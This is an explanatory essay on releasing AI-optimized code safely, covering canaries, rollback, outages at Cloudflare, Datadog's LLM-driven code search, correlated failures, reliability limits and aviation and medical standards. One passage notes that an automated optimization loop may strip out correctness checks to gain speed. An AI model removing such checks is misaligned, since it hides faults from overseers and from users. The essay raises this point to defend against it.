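Google prefers errors and response times to processor use as canary measures, because processor use can vary without affecting users. But if a batch is meant to reduce processor use, the team has to measure it to confirm the gain. The team should count only the template engine's processor time, since other programs on the machine may also be using the processor.

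A 12-hour canary can miss a slow memory leak, like the one in the old version of Bun. If the new code leaks 20 MB an hour and the machine has 2 GB of free memory, the service will run for about four days before it fails. Daily releases can hide the leak for months, because each release restarts the program and frees the memory. The service may fail during a holiday, when nobody is releasing new versions.

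Business measures, such as the share of visits that end in a purchase, can reveal faults that don't produce errors, but they do so slowly. If 3% of visits normally end in a purchase, detecting a fall to 2.85% takes about 198,000 visits in each group, and many customers may have seen the fault by then.

The most useful measure for optimized code is how often its output differs from the reference version's. After full release, the team can keep measuring this by also sending a sample of live requests to the reference version. Sampling one request in a thousand gives 86,400 comparisons a day. If a day passes without a mismatch, the mismatch rate is probably below 0.0035%, or about 3,000 mismatched pages a day. This limit is much weaker than the one from a full day of shadow running, but the team can continue the comparison for as long as it keeps the reference version.

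The team may also want to keep 1% of traffic on the old version for some weeks. Once every machine runs the new code, the team can compare the service only with its own past, so it may not be able to tell whether a drop in sales came from the batch, a holiday or a competitor's discount.

### Crashes and silent wrong answers

A crash usually produces an error that monitoring can count. But if the program prints the wrong total on an invoice, the response still arrives quickly and the error rate stays the same. The customer may not notice the mistake until weeks later, or may never notice it.

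An efficiency change to Claude Code introduced a silent fault of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour without use. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later step of the session. The model therefore kept losing the record of why it had made earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. The deletions also prevented the program from reusing cached work, which probably made the affected sessions more expensive and which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

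Anthropic shipped a faulty change on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April, after spending more than a week finding the cause. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic had also made two other changes that worsened results for different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. The company has since promised longer waiting periods and more gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

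A team can turn some silent errors into visible ones by adding checks to the program. For example, the shop could compare each invoice total with the sum of its items and raise an alarm if they differ. Because such checks take time to run, an optimization loop may remove them, so the team should put them outside the code that the agent can edit.

Nobody knows how often faulty AI-written code reaches users. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a New Relic survey in which a large majority of organisations had at least one production failure linked to AI code in six months. This is weak evidence that AI code fails more often than human-written code, because New Relic sells monitoring software, the survey relies on managers' own reports, and companies that write most of their code with AI would have some failures linked to it even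 if it were better than what their programmers write.

### An outage that skipped the stages

On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare's service failed worldwide for 27 minutes. An optimization made weeks earlier contributed to the failure, according to the company's own account, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019). Programmers had reworked the firewall, which blocks attacks on customers' websites, to use less processor time, and had mistakenly removed a protection against regular expressions that use too much of it.

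An engineer then wrote a firewall rule with a regular expression that could try a huge number of ways to match the same text. Graham-Cumming shows the problem with a shortened pattern, which takes 23 steps to match `x=x` but 555 steps if 20 x's follow the equals sign. The rule passed review and the tests, which checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests but not how much processor time it used.

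Cloudflare released the rule in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall records what it would block but lets everything through. As in shadow running, nobody used the rule's output. But the rule still ran on the live machines and used up their processing capacity.

```
13:42   The release begins
13:45   The first alarm sounds
14:00   Engineers identify the firewall as the cause
14:02   They consider switching it off worldwide
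14:07   They switch it off
14:09   Traffic returns to normal
14:52   They restore the repaired firewall
```

Cloudflare released its other software first to a location used only by employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three canary locations, and finally everywhere. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to attacks, although this rule wasn't urgent. A canary release would very probably have caught the problem, because the first alarm came within three minutes.

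Rolling back the change was also harder than it should have been. The written rollback plan required two complete builds of the firewall. Engineers could switch the firewall off instead, but the outage had disabled the system they used to sign in to their control panel, and they had rarely practised the other way of signing in. Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the missing protection, inspected all 3,868 rules, and decided to release rules in stages except during an active attack.

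### When rollback fails

Rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code has done. If the new version saved wrong totals for two hours, those totals remain in the database. The team can repair them if it kept the original inputs and recorded which version wrote each total. If a faulty cache showed one customer's address to another, the company can't reverse the disclosure, though it can replace any leaked passwords or keys. It also can't unsend an email, and it can refund a charge only after finding out who paid it. The team can reduce such harm by delaying irreversible actions during the canary or by having the old version approve them.

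The old version may also be unable to read data that the new version has saved, for example if an optimization stores pages in a more compact format. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* explains how Amazon Web Services avoids this by changing formats in two releases. Its example is a switch from XML to JSON.

```
Release     Can read          Writes
Old         XML               XML
Prepare     XML and JSON      XML
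Activate    XML and JSON      JSON
```

After the last release, the team can safely roll back to the middle release, which reads both formats, but not to the oldest, which can't read JSON. AWS therefore has to finish deploying the middle release to every server before it starts writing JSON.

Later work can also make rollback harder. Suppose a programmer adds a feature a month after the batch, and the feature relies on the batch's new scanner. Removing the batch would then break the feature. A *feature switch*, a setting that chooses between two pieces of code without a new release, lets the program keep both scanners and change between them within seconds. The programmer then has to make the feature work with both, which takes time but keeps rollback possible.

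One switch for the whole batch, or one for each main mechanism, is easier to test than one for each of the 93 changes. Even five switches allow 32 combinations, and the team can't assume that an untested combination works.

The switch can also be faulty. In December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that Cloudflare says did not make changes gradually. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, this led to a 25-minute outage that affected 28% of the company's web traffic. Cloudflare has since extended staged release and automatic rollback to most of its configuration changes, and in April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using its emergency tools.

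A team can practise during the canary by rolling back a healthy version. It should time the rollback and check that the old version can read everything the new one has written.

The reference version needs security fixes as well as new features. If programmers fix a security hole only in the fast code, a later rollback would reopen it. Once the team stops maintaining the reference version, they can respond to a fault only by repairing the fast code.

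### Replacing code while the service runs

*Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, by Chen and Nalla, describes how Datadog automated the path from optimizing code to running it live for one narrow task. The company applied this to Unicron, a service that combines customers' measurements into sums, averages and maximums for their charts. One server processes the measurements while another searches for faster code.

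```
1. SPECIALIZE  Write one customer's settings into the code as constants.
2. SEARCH      Have a language model rewrite the code over several rounds.
3. PROVE       Check safety properties of the libraries that decode messages.
4. COMPARE     Run the new code on real messages kept from the search.
               Reject it if its output differs from the original's.
5. SWAP        Give new batches of messages to the new code. Batches
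               already in progress finish on the old code.
```

In one run, the service went from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second, 3.7 times as fast. The old code checked every data point against each of the customer's 100 filters, while the new code looked up the right filter directly. On a second workload, the code became 6.4 times as fast. Datadog had scaled the service down for the test and compared the new code with a general version that serves all customers, so these figures don't show how much the new code would save across the company.

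The proofs cover only the decoding libraries and establish properties such as valid memory access, not that the new sums equal the old ones. The evidence for equal sums comes from the held-back messages, which may not include a kind of measurement that the customer starts sending next week. Chen and Nalla's claim that a machine can check every property they care about is therefore too strong for correct output, and they rely on that claim to argue that the system can work without people.

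Other parts of the design limit the damage. The new code runs in a *sandbox*, which blocks access to the rest of the server unless Datadog allows it. Each swap affects only one customer and one set of settings. But all of that customer's new messages go to the new code at once, and Chen and Nalla describe no canary stage, continued comparison or automatic rollback after the swap. If the new code produced a wrong sum, the service could show it in the customer's charts without reporting an error.

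Datadog could reduce this risk by continuing to run the old code on 1% of messages and comparing the results. The old code takes about 3.7 times as long per message, so this would add roughly 3.7% to the processing work. The service would still be about 3.6 times as fast as before.

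## When accepting code that nobody has traced is rational

Tests, proofs and staged releases lower the risk of a batch but seldom remove it, so a team has to decide whether the faster code is worth the remaining risk. That depends on both how likely a fault is and how much harm it could do, so evidence that is good enough for a template engine may be far too weak for an insulin pump.

### The decision rule

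```
Accept the batch if   G > p × L + U

G   expected gain while the code is in use
p   chance that the batch contains a fault its tests have missed
L   expected loss if it does
U   added cost of maintaining the code
```

The rule leaves out the cost of the search and the tests because the team has already spent that money. The team should count those costs earlier, when it decides whether to start a run.

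In this invented example, a company expects a batch to save $360,000 in computing costs over six months, after which it plans to replace the code. It estimates a 10% chance of a surviving fault and $100,000 in added upkeep. A typical fault costs $50,000 an hour if it affects all traffic. The canary receives 1% of traffic, so a fault there costs $500 an hour. The team catches four in five faults at this stage, each after 15 hours and $7,500 in losses. The remaining one in five reaches all traffic and lasts 24 hours, which costs $1.2 million.

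```
Expected loss from a fault   0.8 × $7,500 + 0.2 × $1,200,000 = $246,000

Expected fault loss          0.10 × $246,000                 =  $24,600
Upkeep                                                         $100,000
Expected cost                                                  $124,600
Expected gain                                                  $360,000
```

The batch is worth accepting because its expected net gain is $235,400. Each safeguard affects a different part of the calculation, as shown in the table, where only one safeguard changes at a time.

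| Change to the example | What it affects | Expected fault loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $24,600 |
| Better tests halve the chance of a fault | Chance | $12,300 |
| The team skips the canary, so every fault reaches all traffic for 24 hours | Exposure | $120,000 |
| Better monitoring finds a missed fault so that it lasts 6 hours, not 24 | Duration | $6,600 |
| Rollback fails after full release, and a repair takes another 24 hours | Loss after discovery | $48,600 |

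Now suppose that one fault in ten also causes an irreversible loss of $30 million, for example by publishing customers' medical records. This adds 0.10 × 0.10 × $30 million, or $300,000, to the expected cost. The total is now $424,600, so the company should reject the batch. Rollback doesn't help, because it can't make the records private again.

The irreversible loss also makes the decision much more sensitive to the 10% estimate. Without that loss, the batch would be worth accepting even if it were certain to contain a fault, since $246,000 plus $100,000 is still less than $360,000. With it, the batch is worth accepting only if the chance of a fault is below 8%, and nobody can reliably tell 8% from 10%. Even after 20 similar batches without a fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $30 million has a further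 reason to refuse, because it wouldn't survive to make up the loss on later batches.

The company can also have only part of the batch traced. Suppose only a few of the changes touch medical records, and for $40,000 an engineer can trace those changes and catch nine in ten of the irreversible faults. The expected cost of irreversible faults falls from $300,000 to $30,000, and the total expected cost, including the engineer's time, becomes $194,600. The batch is again worth accepting, although nobody has traced most of it.

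### Safeguards with the same blind spot

The example assumes that the canary catches four in five faults that pass the tests. These faults are likely to be harder to find than average, so the team can't take this figure from the canary's catch rate for all faults.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose the tests, the benchmark's output check and the canary each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, one fault in a thousand would get past all three. But suppose 5% of faults appear only on 29 February. If the tests use a different, fixed date, the benchmark uses pages recorded in spring, and the canary runs in October, all three miss those faults, and at least 50 in a thousand get through.

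Engineers have long known about this problem from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that 27 programmers had written separately from one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Each program decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

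Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is enormous, even though a small one could contain them. Programs by different agents, in different programming languages, failed on exactly the same inputs.

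Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, so correlated safeguards are worth having. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), groups of five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independence would have given, and groups whose programs all came from one model achieved less than 30%.

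Two checks can also share a mistaken definition of the right answer. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit. The project calculated seven published counts in two ways, with different languages and data structures. The two ways agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The project had reported that the catalogues disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit, but the best later figure was 220. Both calculations had imported the same list of status codes and treated any code missing from it as "still in orbit". For example, one catalogue ended its record of Gemini 8 when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, so the project counted Gemini 8 as still in orbit and reported a conflict with the other catalogue, which recorded its landing.

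Rovai then asked three language models to write independent checks for the count that had come out as 932. Of 75 attempts, 72 repeated the original mistake, including 29 of the 30 in which the prompt included the catalogue's definitions of the codes. This is one mistake in one project, and the models had no tools to look anything up. Optimized code is less exposed to this problem because the old program usually determines the right answer. But if the harness that compares the versions misreads both outputs in the same way, it will report a match.

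A team can look for shared blind spots by listing where each safeguard gets its inputs and its definition of a correct answer. Two safeguards that get both from the same source should count as little more than one. A proof that covers all inputs, a fuzzer, or a test suite from another project adds more than another replay of the same traffic.

### Template engines, payments and aircraft

| | Template engine | Payment system | Flight or medical software |
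|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fault | A page shows the wrong text | A customer pays twice, or the wrong person receives the money | An aircraft gets a wrong command, or a patient a wrong dose |
| What rollback can repair | Most pages, once the engine renders them again | Some payments, if the records are sound and the recipient can repay | Nothing, if somebody has been hurt |
| Use of a canary | A cheap way to find common faults | Useful with small payments and a daily check of the accounts | Puts the first users in danger |
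| Changes that a person should trace | Those that affect security, private data or shared data | Those that decide who pays whom, and how much | Every change that could contribute to an injury |

The columns describe uses, so the same program can belong in more than one column. A fault in a template engine can injure somebody if a pharmacy uses the engine to print dosage labels. A payment company could accept untraced code for drawing the charts in a monthly report while tracing every change to the code that moves money.

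Some fields also have their own ways of exposing silent errors. An accounting system records each payment as money leaving one account and entering another, so a program can check that the two sides match. That check catches a payment recorded on only one side but misses one that went to the wrong account.

### One failure in a billion hours

Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a probability of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why testing can't show that software meets such a target. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years.

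Butler and Finelli consider two ways around this. In the first, an engineer repairs each bug as it appears and predicts the failure rate from the improvement so far. For one program in an earlier experiment, removing six bugs reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the engineer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

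The engineer could instead run three versions and use the majority output. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. But if a shared fault makes them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

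They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in normal use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, the test takes about 1.3 years. Flight controls already receive at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing them at that rate saves no time.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. His view is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which concerns extremely low failure rates.

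The argument also applies to code that people wrote. Reading code doesn't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours either, but it can reveal a fault that no practical test would trigger. A team that gives up tracing for this kind of software needs a proof or some other argument from the design, because more testing can't replace tracing.

### What the flight and medical standards require

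*DO-178C* is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities that can meet them, and evidence that a developer has met them. The objectives depend on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft, and range from the strictest at Level A to none at Level E.

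Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, set out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, the developer argues that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. Level C adds detailed requirements and the software's architecture, and Level B adds more checking by people independent of the developer. Assessment at Level D therefore comes close to judging software by its behaviour, but from Level C upward somebody has to connect the code to a design. Holloway and Graydon point out that the whole argument depends on a separate safety process and on correct requirements for the aircraft system.

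DO-178C requires *traceability* in both directions, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. A reviewer must be able to follow each requirement forward to the code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Traceability records why the code exists, so it requires less than tracing the code does. An unexplained shortcut would still fail the traceability requirement at the stricter levels, even if it never gave a wrong answer.

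The standard also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. NASA's software handbook calls it a stringent but achievable criterion. The shortcut for stored integers described earlier needs three tests:

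```
Decision: use the stored text if n >= 0 and n <= 999

Test         n >= 0    n <= 999    Stored text?
n = 7        true      true        yes
n = -1       false     true        no
n = 5000     true      false       no
```

These tests would detect a version that had lost the check for negative numbers, but not one that used 1000 as the limit instead of 999, because all three numbers would still take the right path through the code. Tests with full coverage can therefore miss a wrong answer at the boundary.

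At Level A, developers can't take the compiler's output entirely on trust. Morton explains in *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* that they must verify machine code they can't trace directly to the source, such as array checks that the compiler has added.

*IEC 62304* is the corresponding standard for medical device software. According to MathWorks' *IEC 62304*, it bases the required rigour on the harm a patient could suffer, from Class A for the least to Class C for the most. It requires traceability between requirements, architecture, code, tests and risk controls. It covers processes more than methods and doesn't prescribe a coverage measure such as MC/DC. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* notes that the standard also excludes final validation of the device, so a manufacturer that follows it must still show that the device meets its users' needs.

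A second edition of IEC 62304 was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). The draft would merge Classes B and C into one level. Johner Institute reports a discussion in Germany about letting manufacturers restore a similar distinction between them in their own development plans.

Recent regulatory papers on AI mostly concern products that contain AI, but a product can contain no AI and still run code that an AI wrote. In August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, asked for comments on devices that contain generative AI. Its discussion paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It does suggest assessing risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, as Arnold & Porter's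 *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. A 2026 paper by EASA likewise discusses systems that learn from data. A manufacturer that wants to use machine-optimized code in conventional software therefore still has to satisfy the existing standards.

### How much understanding to require

A team could ship only code that at least one person understands. A sound explanation of the code covers inputs that nobody has tried, and whoever can give it can also repair the code quickly. The team also keeps what Naur called the theory of the program. However, people overestimate their own understanding, and nearly every team already relies on compiled code that none of its members has read.

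The policy can also cost more than it saves. Suppose that tracing each of the 93 changes in the invented batch takes four hours, at $150 an hour. Tracing them all would cost $55,800, but without an irreversible loss, the expected loss from faults is only $24,600. Even if tracing caught every fault, it would pay for itself only if it also cut upkeep costs by about $31,000. It might, since upkeep is expensive largely because nobody understands the code.

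Another policy is to judge code by its behaviour alone. Users benefit or suffer only from what a program does, and this policy holds people and machines to the same standard. *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with such approvals, makes a similar argument. Innolitics says that no code is compliant by itself and that compliance lies in the evidence around the code. Other consultants consider "dark code", Innolitics's term for code that no person has read, too opaque for a medical device. The process that Innolitics recommends still includes careful review and repair of the code, so even this defence of AI-written code does not rely on behaviour alone.

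Testers can observe only a sample of a program's behaviour, and Butler and Finelli showed how little a sample can establish when failures must be extremely rare. Reading the code also helps testers choose the sample. A tester who has seen the limit of 999 in the code will probably test 1000, which a tester who hasn't read the code may never think to try. A program's behaviour today is also poor evidence of how easily programmers can change its code next year.

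A team can instead require more understanding as the possible irreversible harm grows. This fits the decision rule, because tracing a change takes about the same effort whatever the program is for, but prevents a larger loss where nobody can undo the harm. DO-178C and IEC 62304 already work roughly this way. But teams may misjudge the harm. Cloudflare's engineers didn't expect one firewall rule to stop their whole service, and a library's author may not know that a hospital uses it. A team in a hurry also has a reason to call its own software harmless.

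This third policy is still the easiest to defend, provided somebody outside the development team assesses the harm, as in aviation's separate safety process. The team can also limit how much code it has to trace. For example, an untraced program could calculate a drug dose if a short, fully traced program rejected any dose above the safe maximum. The short program would prevent a massive overdose but not a dose within the limit that was wrong for the patient, so the team would have to trace the calculation too if such an error could do serious harm. A machine-checked proof could replace much of that tracing, though somebody would still have to understand the theorem and its assumptions.

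### Who answers for a failure, and who pays

An AI agent can't pay compensation or lose a professional licence, so people and companies have to answer for the code it writes. Innolitics makes this point about security, for which the manufacturer stays responsible even if a language model wrote the code. If nobody has traced the code, people can be held responsible for the decisions that led to its acceptance. A company can record who approved the list of permitted inputs, who checked the harness, and who decided to release the batch. If a malformed template then breaks a shop, investigators know whom to ask whether leaving such templates out of the tests was reasonable.

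Holding people responsible for code they approved is fair only if they had the time and authority to reject it. An engineer who has to approve 93 changes in an hour takes the blame without being able to prevent the fault. For software that could injure someone, the person who accepts the risk should also be able to explain the evidence to an outside investigator.

The company that accepts the batch may not bear the loss. In the invented example, suppose the irreversible $30 million loss falls entirely on customers whose records become public. The company's own expected cost is still $124,600, so it accepts the batch and expects to gain $235,400. When the customers' losses are included, the expected result is a loss of $64,600.

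Making the company liable corrects this only if it can pay. If it has $5 million, it can't lose more than that. The irreversible loss therefore adds at most $50,000 to its expected cost, so it still accepts the code. Insurance can cover more, and an insurer may demand better evidence before it agrees to provide cover. But money doesn't fully compensate someone for a serious injury, and customers can't claim for harm they never discover or can't connect to the code.

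In open-source projects, the people who decide to accept the code are even further removed from those who bear the loss if it fails. The licences usually disclaim liability, and the maintainers may never learn who uses the program. Maintainers can at least announce that a release contains code nobody has traced, and keep the older version available and secure, so that hospitals and hobbyists can each decide which version to use.

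A company that counts losses to other people as its own will reject some batches of code that a less careful competitor accepts, and the competitor may then be able to charge lower prices. Companies are therefore unlikely to solve this problem individually where the harm to others is severe, which is a reason for regulators to set a minimum standard of evidence for everyone.
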